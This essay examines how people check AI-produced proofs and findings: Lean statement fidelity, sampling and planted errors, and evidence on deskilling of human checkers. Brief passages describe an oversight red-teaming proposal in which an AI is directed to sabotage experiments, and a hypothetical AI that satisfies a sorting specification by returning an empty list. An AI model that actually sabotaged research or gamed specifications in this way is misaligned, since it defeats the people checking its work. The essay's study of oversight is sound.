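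An answer is wrong if people correctly uphold an objection to it, but, as Marro and colleagues stress, it may still be wrong if nobody finds an error. They tried the method on mathematics with eight models, and the scores were stable and correlated well with other measures of ability. This is good evidence that the method can rank models, but weaker evidence that any particular answer is correct.

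### The right proof of the wrong statement

Kallel and El Louadi, in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, separate three questions that people treat as one when they call a proof verified. The first is whether every step follows from the rules, which a machine can check at a cost falling towards zero. The second is statement fidelity, or whether the formal statement matches the question people were asking. An expert has to judge this, and the cost per result stays about the same. The third is whether the result is new and important. A field decides this over time, and deciding gets harder as more claims arrive.

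A proof can be valid but prove something other than the intended statement. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, imagine an AI system that makes the same mistake as Buzzard's two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, but the system allows zeros and so "disproves" it. Anyone who knows that the theorem excludes zero can spot the mistake without reading the real proof, which is far beyond most mathematicians.

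Other mistakes are harder to see. Kallel and El Louadi describe one that Scharf noticed in 2017 in Hales's work on the Kepler conjecture. Hales's theorem is that equal spheres can fill at most π/√18 + c/r of a large ball of radius r. The first term is about 74 per cent, and c/r allows for effects near the ball's surface. Mathematicians wanted a single number c that works for every packing, but in the theorem c can depend on the packing. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a c", but the order changes the meaning, just as "everyone has a mother" doesn't mean that one person is everyone's mother.

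The weaker version still gives the result most people care about. For any one packing, c/r shrinks to zero as the ball grows, so no packing can fill more than about 74 per cent of space in the long run. But with a single c, a radius of 100c would guarantee that no packing exceeds the limit by more than one percentage point, and the weaker version gives no single radius that works for every packing. To judge whether the slip matters, a person needs to know what the theorem is for, but not how Hales proved it.

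### Nine people and an old question about distances

In May 2026, mathematicians checked an AI result in the traditional way, by reading the argument. The result concerns a problem Erdős posed in 1946, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He found that a square grid gives many such pairs if one rescales it so that a distance that occurs often becomes 1. For example, 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², so a point well inside a grid of whole numbers has 16 others at distance √65. Larger numbers that are sums of two squares in many ways give a number of pairs that grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε above zero, the number of pairs is at most n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

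OpenAI announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved this. The model replaced the numbers behind the grid with number systems of higher and higher dimension, where many more steps have length exactly 1, and then projected the points onto the plane.

The same day, Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues published *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), which contains a shorter version of the proof that people had understood and checked. They also traced the main ideas to earlier work in number theory and simplified the argument. Sawin, for instance, saw that one suitable prime number could replace the several that the model had used.

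Their version shows that some arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, a tiny improvement but enough to refute the conjecture. Sawin soon raised δ to 0.014114, as Senger (2026) reports in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*. According to Quanta Magazine, related techniques solved other important problems within days.

The nine authors did not all check the proof themselves. W. T. Gowers writes in the *Remarks* that he lacked the background in number theory to assess it in detail. When he first heard about the result on a video call, he thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent an evening coming to terms with what this meant for mathematicians. An email to all the authors the next morning made clear that the model had shown the conjecture to be false. Gowers had misunderstood the statement of the result, and one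 sentence was enough to correct him.

Thomas Bloom addresses Kallel and El Louadi's third question, whether the result matters, by asking whether people now understand discrete geometry better. He gives a qualified yes. The proof shows that deep number theory is more useful for such problems than people had suspected, but it introduces no powerful new geometric tools. The nine could discuss this immediately because some of them understood the argument.

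### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed on 1 August, this time with a Lean proof for every result. Kallel and El Louadi found that the 218 new definitions in the formal statements were very unevenly spread. Two results needed only three each. Another, about a problem that matters for cryptography, needed 40, including its own model of a computer and its own definition of NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. OpenAI labelled the whole collection "agent-reviewed" in its records, which suggests but doesn't prove that no human expert had compared the statements with the original questions.

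One of the ten results was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture. One can build an algebra from any group, called its group von Neumann algebra, and different groups sometimes have the same one. For example, the two-digit binary numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a group if we add them with carrying and ignore any overflow, so that 01 + 01 = 10. They form a different group if we add them without carrying, so that 01 + 01 = 00, but both groups have the same algebra.

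Connes conjectured that this cannot happen if a group has infinite conjugacy classes and a kind of rigidity called property (T). The conjugacy class of an element g consists of the elements hgh⁻¹, where h is any element of the group. As Weisstein explains in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, a group has infinite conjugacy classes if it is infinite and every element except the identity belongs to an infinite class.

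Within a day of OpenAI's release, a critique claimed that the new groups do not have infinite conjugacy classes. theHigherGeometer was still sharing its abstract on 13 September. According to the abstract, the critique traces the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean, the conjecture remains open, and the objections have their own Lean proofs, which compile without errors. So Lean had apparently accepted proofs from both sides. Unless Lean has a bug, it can't accept contradictory results about the same groups under the same definitions, so at least one side must have misdescribed what it had proved.

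Kallel and El Louadi report that a mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, that commentators found an apparent error in its group theory, and that its author's institution seemed to exist only as a website. Some people asked language models which side was right. Four weeks after the release, Kallel and El Louadi could find no specialist who had read the 223-line formal statement and publicly explained what it meant.

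Kallel and El Louadi argue that reading the statement would not have been enough anyway, because the dispute was about whether the groups, as OpenAI had built them, satisfied the condition on conjugacy classes. This seems wrong, because a counterexample only has to exist. They also say that the statement includes this condition and defines it in the standard way. If the statement's other 21 definitions are also right, then some pair of groups refutes the conjecture, however OpenAI built them.

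But judging those definitions takes expertise. For example, the statement tests property (T) only on spaces at the same level as the group in Lean's hierarchy of sizes, and Kallel and El Louadi leave open whether this matters. It shouldn't matter for countable groups like these, because a countable group that fails the test on a large space also fails it on a smaller space inside it. A specialist would know this from the general theory without reading OpenAI's proof.

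There is now little doubt that the conjecture is false. *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) gives a different counterexample. AI systems did most of the work of finding it, and Zhou then revised and checked it. A first manuscript was ready by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou explains that both counterexamples exploit the same weakness. Each group consists of an abelian part, where the order of addition doesn't matter, and a second group that acts on it. The algebra depends on how the second group moves the points of a related space, and it can stay the same when the addition changes. OpenAI changed the addition, much as in the binary example, so that one group has elements of order four and the other has none. Zhou kept the addition and changed the action.

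Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups as satisfying both conditions, and Weisstein lists the conjecture as disproved by OpenAI. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a paper on Anthropic's website, gives another counterexample, so the conjecture would still be false even if OpenAI's formal statement were flawed. No specialist seems to have published a judgment on the formal statement. Mathematicians got around the dispute by using a conventional paper that other specialists could read.

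Kallel and El Louadi attribute the different outcomes in May and August to experts taking part in May but not in August. That is plausible, but the questions also differ in how easy they are to understand. A child can understand what it means for two points to be one unit apart, while few mathematicians could state Connes's conjecture exactly from memory. Two cases can't show which difference mattered more, and Kallel and El Louadi accept that their cases may not be representative.

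### Could machines judge the statements too?

Kallel and El Louadi go further and argue that no machine can check statement fidelity, even in principle. Suppose we want a formal check that a statement S means the same as an informal question Q. The check must compare S with a formal version of Q, so somebody writes one, S′. But then we have to ask whether S′ means the same as Q, which is the problem we started with. The chain ends only when a person judges, without a formal check, that some formal statement means the same as Q. They take this reasoning from James Fetzer, who argued in 1988 that a proof about a program cannot show that a physical machine will behave as the proof assumes.

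The argument is right that nobody can prove fidelity by formal rules alone. But this doesn't mean a person has to judge every statement, because people often act on good evidence without a proof. For example, Ben never proved that Anna could tell the balls apart, but he accepted a one-in-a-million chance of error.

Independent translation is one source of evidence. Two AI systems could each translate the question into Lean, and Lean could check a proof that the translations are equivalent. Suppose that each system gets one translation in ten wrong, independently of the other, and that two wrong translations agree one time in ten. Then both systems are right 81 per cent of the time and agree on a mistake 0.1 per cent of the time, so about one in 800 of the translations they agree on is wrong.

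However, several AI systems can make the same mistake. Suppose one question in fifty depends on a convention that misleads every system in the same way, such as whether zero counts as a natural number. Then at least one in fifty of the translations they agree on will be wrong, no matter how many systems take part.

Separate translations can also share assumptions. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes an AI system's formalization of the unit distance proof in 14,831 lines of Lean and compares it with another AI system's version of about 33,000 lines. Both versions assume the same two earlier theorems without proof. The researchers behind the shorter version checked its statements of those theorems by hand against the original sources. On 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete version that assumes only the axioms of mathematics. People no longer have to trust the two theorems,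 but they still have to judge whether the main statement in Lean matches the original mathematical claim.

Trusted libraries are a better way to save expert effort. Once people have vetted a definition, thousands of later theorems can use it, and experts only have to judge how each theorem combines definitions. The Fermat mistake shows that this last step still matters, because the library's definition of the natural numbers is fine but was used for a question about positive numbers. Klowden and Tao also mention that, in theory, someone could subtly tamper with an important definition in a library such as Mathlib, which could change the meaning of every theorem that uses it.

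Lean can also help test new definitions. If a definition of infinite conjugacy classes is right, we should be able to prove that no finite group satisfies it and that certain familiar infinite groups do. Such proofs can catch crude errors, though someone still has to choose good tests.

An AI system could also read the question in English and the statement in Lean and judge whether they match. The regress argument doesn't rule this out, since the system would give an opinion, as a human expert does, and not a formal proof. A related proposal is to use benchmarks to certify automatic translations. Kallel and El Louadi object that benchmarks rely on pairs of questions and statements that people have already matched, so they cannot certify a translation of a new question.

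That is true of any single question, but experts could also check a random sample of the AI system's verdicts on new questions. If 299 checks found no errors, they would again support an upper limit of 1 per cent on the error rate. The chain of judgments would still end with people, who would judge 299 statements instead of ten million. A dispute about a single result, such as the counterexample to Connes's conjecture, would still need an expert to judge that result.

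### The question or the argument

To check a formal proof, people need to understand the question, including every definition in it, but not the argument. They also must check that the formal statement covers everything its authors claim. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a case from this week. OpenAI posted six papers about exotic spheres, four-dimensional spaces with the same topology as an ordinary sphere but a different notion of smoothness. According to a public report, Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to refute a famous conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many, but the accepted proof does not show this.

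The Navier–Stokes problem raised a similar difficulty. It has several official versions, and OpenAI's solution covers those where an outside force pushes the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that formalizing and checking the proof in Lean took 17 hours. When that paper appeared in late September, mathematicians were still checking whether the formal statement matched the claim.

Without a formal proof, checkers usually need to understand at least part of the argument. Klowden and Tao say that experienced mathematicians judge a proof partly by its "smell", such as whether it has a clear strategy for the hard parts, before they check the details. If the strategy is clear, they can hope to repair a small error. Klowden and Tao worry that AI systems trained only for formal correctness will produce "odorless" proofs, which would offer few such cues.

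Reading a proof has also been a way to check the statement it proves. Kallel and El Louadi point out that someone who went through a proof line by line had to understand the objects in it and would tend to notice if the statement made no sense. When Lean checks the proof, somebody has to check the statement separately. They suggest that journals require this check for formal results and name the person who did it. In some fields very few people can do the check, because it takes both a specialist's knowledge and fluency in Lean.

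The same problem arises with software. Suppose someone asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a computer can prove that it does. A person can see what is wrong without reading the program or the proof, but they need to know that a sorted list should contain the same numbers as the original.

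## Will checkers keep their skill if few people understand the field?

Checkers may lose skill as fewer people understand a field, and checking a random sample of results would not reveal the loss. Sampling can limit the error rate even when people understand very little, but only if the checkers recognize mistakes when they see them. Programmers at Microsoft said that reviewers who knew the code were more likely to catch subtle bugs. If the same is true of proofs and findings, people who stop understanding a field's results may later be unable to check them.

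### A clean sample from a worse checker

Suppose a fraction p of results are wrong, and checkers catch a fraction c of the wrong ones they examine. Each random check exposes a mistake with probability cp. If 299 checks find no mistakes, the checkers can conclude only that cp is below 1 per cent, so p is below 1 per cent divided by c.

| Share of mistakes that checkers catch | Limit on the error rate after 299 clean checks | Chance of a clean sample if 0.5% of results are wrong | Clean checks needed for a 1% limit |
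|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 22% | 299 |
| 70% | 1.4% | 35% | 427 |
| 30% | 3.3% | 64% | 998 |
| 10% | 10% | 86% | 2,995 |

When checkers find no errors in a sample, the results may be correct or the checkers may have missed the errors. Worse checkers miss more, so a field that was losing its ability to check would find fewer errors, and might take that as a reason to spend even less on understanding. Bad checkers may also reject correct results, but others can review and overturn a rejection, whereas they have no reason to review an error that everyone missed.

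If the experts knew that they caught only 30 per cent of mistakes, they could make up for it by doing more checks and still understand almost as many results. In the field with 100,000 expert hours, doing 998 checks of 10 hours each would reduce the number of results they have time to understand from 485 a year to 450. But they have no reason to do more than 299 checks unless they know c, the share of mistakes they catch.

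### Planting errors

Experts can estimate c, the share of errors that checkers catch, by planting errors. An organiser puts a mistake into each of 50 correct results and mixes them into the random sample without telling the checkers which. If the checkers find 35 of the 50, they probably catch between 56 and 81 per cent of such mistakes. If the organiser uses the lower figure to be safe, 299 clean checks of the ordinary results would support an upper limit of about 1.8 per cent on the error rate, with slightly less than 95 per cent confidence because c is also an estimate. If the checkers' skill later falls to 30 per cent, they will find only about 15 of the 50, and the organiser will see the decline even though the ordinary results still look clean. At 10 hours per check, checking the 50 planted errors takes 500 hours a year, enough time to understand two or three results.

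Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal for AI companies by Chan and colleagues, called oversight red-teaming. A company directs an AI system to subvert the company's research, for example by sabotaging experiments, and sees whether its normal oversight catches this. Bodkin and colleagues note that this mainly tests automated oversight, whereas planted errors would test the people.

The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors resemble real ones. Easy errors make checkers look more skilled than they are. A wrong sign, for example, is easier to spot than two phrases in the wrong order, like the slip in Hales's theorem about packing spheres. If Lean has checked a proof, the organiser has to put the mistake in the statement or its definitions, because Lean would reject a broken step. Mistakes that experts once missed make good models, but inventing new ones that could fool an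 expert takes someone who understands the field. An AI system could write them, though a person would still have to judge whether they resemble the mistakes that machines make.

Checkers may also try harder during a test. With 50 planted errors and 299 ordinary results, about one result in seven is wrong, and people who expect errors that often may look more carefully than people who expect almost none. If planting errors keeps checkers alert, that is a benefit, but the estimate holds only while the organiser keeps planting them.

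### Learning with an assistant

Nobody seems to have run such a test on mathematicians over several years, so the best evidence about skill comes from other fields. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library none of them had used. They randomly gave half of them an AI assistant that could write all the necessary code. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

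The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 on average, or about 15 per cent of the marks (the paper says 17). They were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill checkers need most. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more about finding errors because they ran into more of them and had to fix them alone.

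How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. Four programmers who pasted in its code averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent. Two who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood the code averaged 86 per cent. But these groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers might have done better anyway.

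The experiment involved about an hour of learning with a quiz straight afterwards, so it can't show what people would remember a year later, or whether experts lose skills they already have. The early trials also show how hard it can be to measure unaided skill. In the first, 35 per cent of the people in the group without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the second, despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin switched recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to make sure that people followed the rules.

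*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People solved some puzzles alone, then some with help available on request, then more alone. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last round. People asked more often when help cost them less.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments repeatedly show AI can improve people's work at the time but leave their ability to work without it later the same or worse, depending on how they use it. The paper argues that existing data show how people use the skills they have much better than whether they are acquiring new ones, and it does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

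### Looking for polyps

Doctors who perform colonoscopies are checkers of a kind. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a single examination misses about 26 per cent of adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres used the AI only on some days, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 unaided examinations. In the first few months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 unaided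 examinations, about a fifth less often. If a checker's catch rate also fell by about a fifth, from 70 to 55 per cent, the upper limit on the error rate implied by 299 clean checks would rise from 1.4 to 1.8 per cent.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but the gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou (2025) warns in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that other differences between the patients probably remain. She also points out that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

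A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up, and measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 per cent of examinations before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards, but the difference between the first and last figures disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase. For the six experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent, though the uncertainty is large enough that their underlying rate could still have fallen to about 23 per cent.

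Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ because of timing. When Budzyń and colleagues measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss of skill might therefore be temporary. But checkers who use AI all the time would be in the same position as the Polish doctors, so they could still lose skill.

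Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady and the best doctors improved faster. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring, but doctors may improve over three years with or without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting any harm from relying on AI is.

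### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why such losses of skill would be dangerous. She was writing mainly about industrial plants. Engineers automate a job because they think a machine will do it better than a person, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people keep a skill by using it and seeing the results, and an operator who only watches gets little practice. The machine is also likely to fail in unusual situations, when the operator needs more skill than usual. And people find it hard to keep paying attention when almost nothing goes wrong.

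Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant have often run it by hand, and that later operators won't have that experience. This suggests that studies of today's experts may be too reassuring. The Polish doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, almost all of it without AI. Mathematicians who check machine-made proofs today learned their subject by proving things themselves, but those who start in ten years may not have.

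Checkers would also get less practice as the machines improved. If one result in 1,000 is wrong, a team that makes 299 random checks a year will come across a mistake about once every three years. Planted errors could therefore train checkers as well as test them, as long as the organiser tells them afterwards what they missed.

Even skilled people may trust a machine too much. Sánchez describes studies in which doctors judged medical images less accurately when AI gave them a wrong suggestion, and in which bad AI advice misled doctors trained to use AI critically. A test of checkers who normally work with AI should therefore include planted errors that the AI has marked as correct.

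### When good advice reduces effort

Bainbridge's operators lose practice because a machine has taken over their job. In the economic model of Acemoglu and colleagues, people can still do the work but choose to do less of it. Good decisions in the model require both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case, such as a patient's symptoms. A doctor who works hard on a case learns about the patient and adds a little to what all doctors know. AI advice about the patient makes the doctor's own work less useful, so the doctor does less of it and adds less to general knowledge. Doctors ignore this loss because each one's contribution is tiny.

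Let X be the precision of the community's general knowledge. The world keeps changing, so old knowledge goes out of date, and the precision in the next period, X′, follows from

1/X′ = 1/(X + kE) + s,

where E is everyone's total effort, k is how much a unit of effort adds to general knowledge, and s is how fast the world changes. If nobody makes any effort, X shrinks towards zero.

People decide how hard to work by weighing the effort against the reward. The reward is lower when AI advice is more accurate and when general knowledge is poorer. The result depends heavily on the elasticity of effort, ε, roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward falls by 1 per cent. The critical value of ε is 4, at which halving the reward would cut effort to a sixteenth.

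That value comes from comparing the effort people make with the effort needed to maintain general knowledge, X, when little of it is left. The effort needed is proportional to X², and the effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2). Suppose X falls to a hundredth of an already low level. Maintaining it now takes a ten-thousandth of the previous effort. If ε is 2, people still make a hundredth of their previous effort, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. If ε is 6, they make only a millionth, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

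When ε is above 4, a community loses all its general knowledge if it starts with too little or if AI advice exceeds a certain accuracy. When ε is below 4, more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge, but at any given accuracy that knowledge settles above zero. Pooling knowledge across a larger community lets it tolerate more accurate advice, but in very large communities the accuracy they can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of their size.

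Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that the problem is real but raise five objections to the model. The most important is that the prediction of collapse depends on ε, the elasticity of effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure. It probably varies between professions, since doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect. Acemoglu and colleagues similarly note that professional standards, such as minimum years of training, can make effort less elastic.

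Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI can produce general knowledge, as AlphaFold did by predicting protein structures. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this in an extension of their model, in which some general knowledge survives a collapse. The objection is less reassuring about checkers, because correct results that nobody understands would add to the record without making anyone better at spotting mistakes.

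Their other objections are that the model leaves no room for new kinds of skill, that people have raised similar alarms since Socrates worried about writing, and that a cap on AI accuracy is politically unrealistic. The last objection concerns the remedy and doesn't make collapse less likely. Kallel and El Louadi also admit that the comparison with writing has limits, because writing stores the results of reasoning, while AI can do the reasoning.

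Kallel and El Louadi cite some evidence for the first step in the model. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that questions on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But the same discussions may have moved to private chats or company websites. Kallel and El Louadi also read the model as predicting that AI advice will eventually get worse in fields where people stop contributing, and checking that prediction would be a better test. In mathematics, AI systems were still improving rapidly in 2026, though the model is about the long run.

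Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations never overlap and that each consists of identical people. In a real field, older experts can teach younger ones, and some people keep learning however good the machine's answers are. Robbins argues that allowing for this would change the conditions under which knowledge is stable in the model.

### A small corps

If some people keep learning the field, they may be enough to do its checking. Three hundred checks a year at 10 hours each take 3,000 hours, the work of one or two people. A group of 30 could do them in 100 hours each and spend the rest of the year working on problems by hand, which would keep them in practice. Licences and regular tests could keep up their effort even if everyone else relied on AI. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions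 did more to verify an automated system's output.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) offers some support from competitive programming. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users with more signs of letting AI do their practice for them generally improved more slowly, but this was not true of those who had reached elite contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics. The paper suggests that contests without AI select people who use AI to practise better and exclude those who use it to avoid practising. This is a correlation, and the contests choose from a very large pool of programmers, whereas a field with 30 experts and hardly any students would have few people to choose from.

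Evidence that a small corps is enough would have to show its members catching a steady share of planted errors for many years, and new members doing as well as those who trained before AI. Members would also have to be tested subject by subject, because thirty people can't be specialists in everything a random sample might contain. They could catch 70 per cent of planted errors overall but only 10 per cent in a subject that none of them knows well.

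### AI tutors and AI checkers

AI might also help train checkers. Orzeszko and colleagues compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations each, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients, against 30.3 per cent for the others. They also spent about a minute longer looking, though the times were missing for 38 per cent of patients. Frequent alerts during training had perhaps taught them to be thorough. The result is less certain than 6,000 examinations would suggest, because with only three doctors in each group, one or two unusually careful people could account for the difference.

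A convincing trial would randomly assign many trainees to learn with or without AI, then test them months later without it. The test would have to include planted errors that the AI tutor misses, because trainees who learned from it may miss them too.

Perhaps people won't need to keep these skills if independent AI systems can check one another. This already works for the steps of a formal proof. Software such as Lean doesn't lose its ability to check proofs, and several proof checkers accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. For statements, designs and experimental findings, success depends on whether the systems miss different mistakes. If two systems each catch 70 per cent of mistakes, and their misses are independent, together they catch 91 per cent. Five such systems would catch 99.8 per cent.

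Planted errors can also test whether two checking systems miss the same errors. Suppose each system misses 30 out of 100. If their misses are independent, about 9 errors should get past both. If 25 get past both, the second system has raised the catch rate only from 70 to 75 per cent, and adding more systems of the same kind may help very little.

However, people can plant only the kinds of mistakes they think of. To show that human checkers are unnecessary, somebody would have to collect mistakes that were discovered in other ways, such as through program crashes or failed experiments, and find that the AI systems had caught nearly all of them in advance. This would be hardest in pure mathematics, where a wrong definition may have no visible consequences until someone who understands the subject reads it closely.

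## What is lost if results are correct but nobody understands them?

People can still use a correct result as stated even if nobody understands it. But they may not notice when it stops applying, and they will find it harder to adapt the result or see what to ask next. An AI system could make up for much of this practical loss. To see what loss would remain, suppose that checkers keep their skill and machine-produced results are correct.

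Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that gives correct answers to any question but never explains them. It could, for example, provide a vaccine against a new virus. They think most of us would use its answers, and should. The philosopher Yehuda Rav had earlier imagined an oracle that only determines whether mathematical statements are true. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, report that Rav thought it would doom mathematics, because mathematicians invent their methods and concepts while searching for proofs.

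### Three reasons to want understanding

Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons why people should understand results even if AI is better at finding them. First, understanding is an achievement worth having for its own sake. Second, people who understand how something works can anticipate, diagnose and correct its failures. Third, a society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and they cannot contest or correct what they do not understand.

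Reliable results weaken the argument from usefulness most, since people no longer have mistakes to catch. Heidari and Mohseni partly accept this. They assume that AI is more accurate than human researchers, but not that it pursues human ends, so people who understand its results still provide an independent check. If AI were also made to pursue human ends, and people could verify this, they say that usefulness would matter less and the other two reasons would matter as much as before, but the argument from self-government is weaker than they suggest.

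### Trusting the process

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend relying on computer simulations whose results nobody can follow. A simulation can take so many steps that no person could inspect them all. They call such a process epistemically opaque. If people had to inspect every step before they could justifiably believe a result, they could hardly ever believe a simulation.

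Durán and Formanek answer with computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They adapt this from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compares a reliable process to a reliable espresso machine. An unreliable machine may make one good cup by luck, but someone with a reliable machine can expect another good cup tomorrow.

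*Beyond transparency* (2025) applies reliabilism to algorithms in general. It looks for justification outside the algorithm, such as in performance measures, formal methods and the competence of experts. In one example, an algorithm classifies people as criminals or non-criminals. Someone who could see how it worked might think its classifications were justified, but under reliabilism they would not be, because the algorithm is unreliable. People therefore still need evidence that a method works, even when they can see inside it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds that reliability gives people reasons to act on a result, though later evidence can overturn those reasons.

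The theory still requires some understanding. Goldman's original version doesn't require people to show that their methods are reliable, but Durán and Formanek expect researchers to do so. They list four sources of evidence: tests of the program against its mathematical model and of the model against the world, agreement between different models, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Each source needs its own support. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated is untrustworthy if its random number generator isn't random. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of support ends.

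A field could therefore rely on ten million results that nobody understands, if some people understand the methods for testing them. Heidari and Mohseni reply that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but that understanding is a separate aim of science. Their reply is fair, but it doesn't refute the reliabilist's main claim that people may believe and act on such results.

### Medicine without explanations

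Doctors used general anesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and aspirin as a painkiller for nearly as long. A patient who needed surgery in 1900 would have gained nothing by waiting for an explanation of anesthesia. Doctors have prescribed lithium to stabilize mood for over fifty years and still can't fully explain why it helps.

Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Another mistaken theory led doctors to treat advanced breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy followed by bone marrow transplants. Many people expected beta-carotene and retinol to prevent cancer, but in a trial of people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took them developed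 more of it than the control group, and more of them died. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved for any use, though their developers usually had a theory of why they should work.

When theories are this unreliable, a careful trial is better evidence than a plausible explanation. Doctors also rely on experience to make many judgments they couldn't fully explain. Refusing to use an accurate AI system because nobody can explain it would mean missing more diagnoses for the sake of explanations that may be wrong.

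This is a strong argument for testing treatments and using the ones that pass. It is less relevant to the value of a true explanation. The mastectomy surgeons had a theory that nobody had verified, so they did not have a finding they understood. People who already have a proven treatment know that it works, and they would also want to know why if finding out took no time, money or effort.

But waiting for an explanation can do harm. Suppose a new treatment would save 1,000 lives a month. If regulators waited a year for someone to explain it, 12,000 people would die. Heidari and Mohseni would let doctors use the treatment once it had passed clinical trials. They would label it as verified but not understood, and give priority to explaining it afterwards. In an emergency, they would even let researchers hand the investigation and its interpretation entirely to AI, if the stakes were exceptional,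 the public or its representatives had agreed, the researchers disclosed it, and the results got priority for later study.

They concede that this doesn't remove the whole drawback, since resources spent on explaining a treatment that already works can't go towards finding another. But the drawback may be smaller than it looks. If AI systems are much better than people at finding cures, an expert who spends a month on lithium barely slows the search, which would depend more on computing power, laboratories and patients willing to join trials. Research into why treatments work would slow the search mainly when it uses those too, as when a trial of why an old drug works enrols patients who could have tested a new one.

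### Using a result without knowing why it holds

A neural network once predicted deaths among pneumonia patients more accurately than the alternatives. It ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was correct for patients who received the usual treatment, because hospitals typically sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk.

A hospital could safely use the network's predictions to estimate how many of its patients would die next month. But if it used them to decide who could go home, it would take away the intensive care that had made the predictions accurate. Knowing that the network was accurate wouldn't be enough to tell the safe use from the deadly one, but someone who knew about the intensive care would see the difference.

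One remedy is to allow each system only for the tasks on which people have tested it, as regulators approve drugs for particular conditions. This works well when there are few uses and the tests are harmless. But a trial that sent patients with asthma home could kill some of them. People who understand a result can rule out some uses without trying them.

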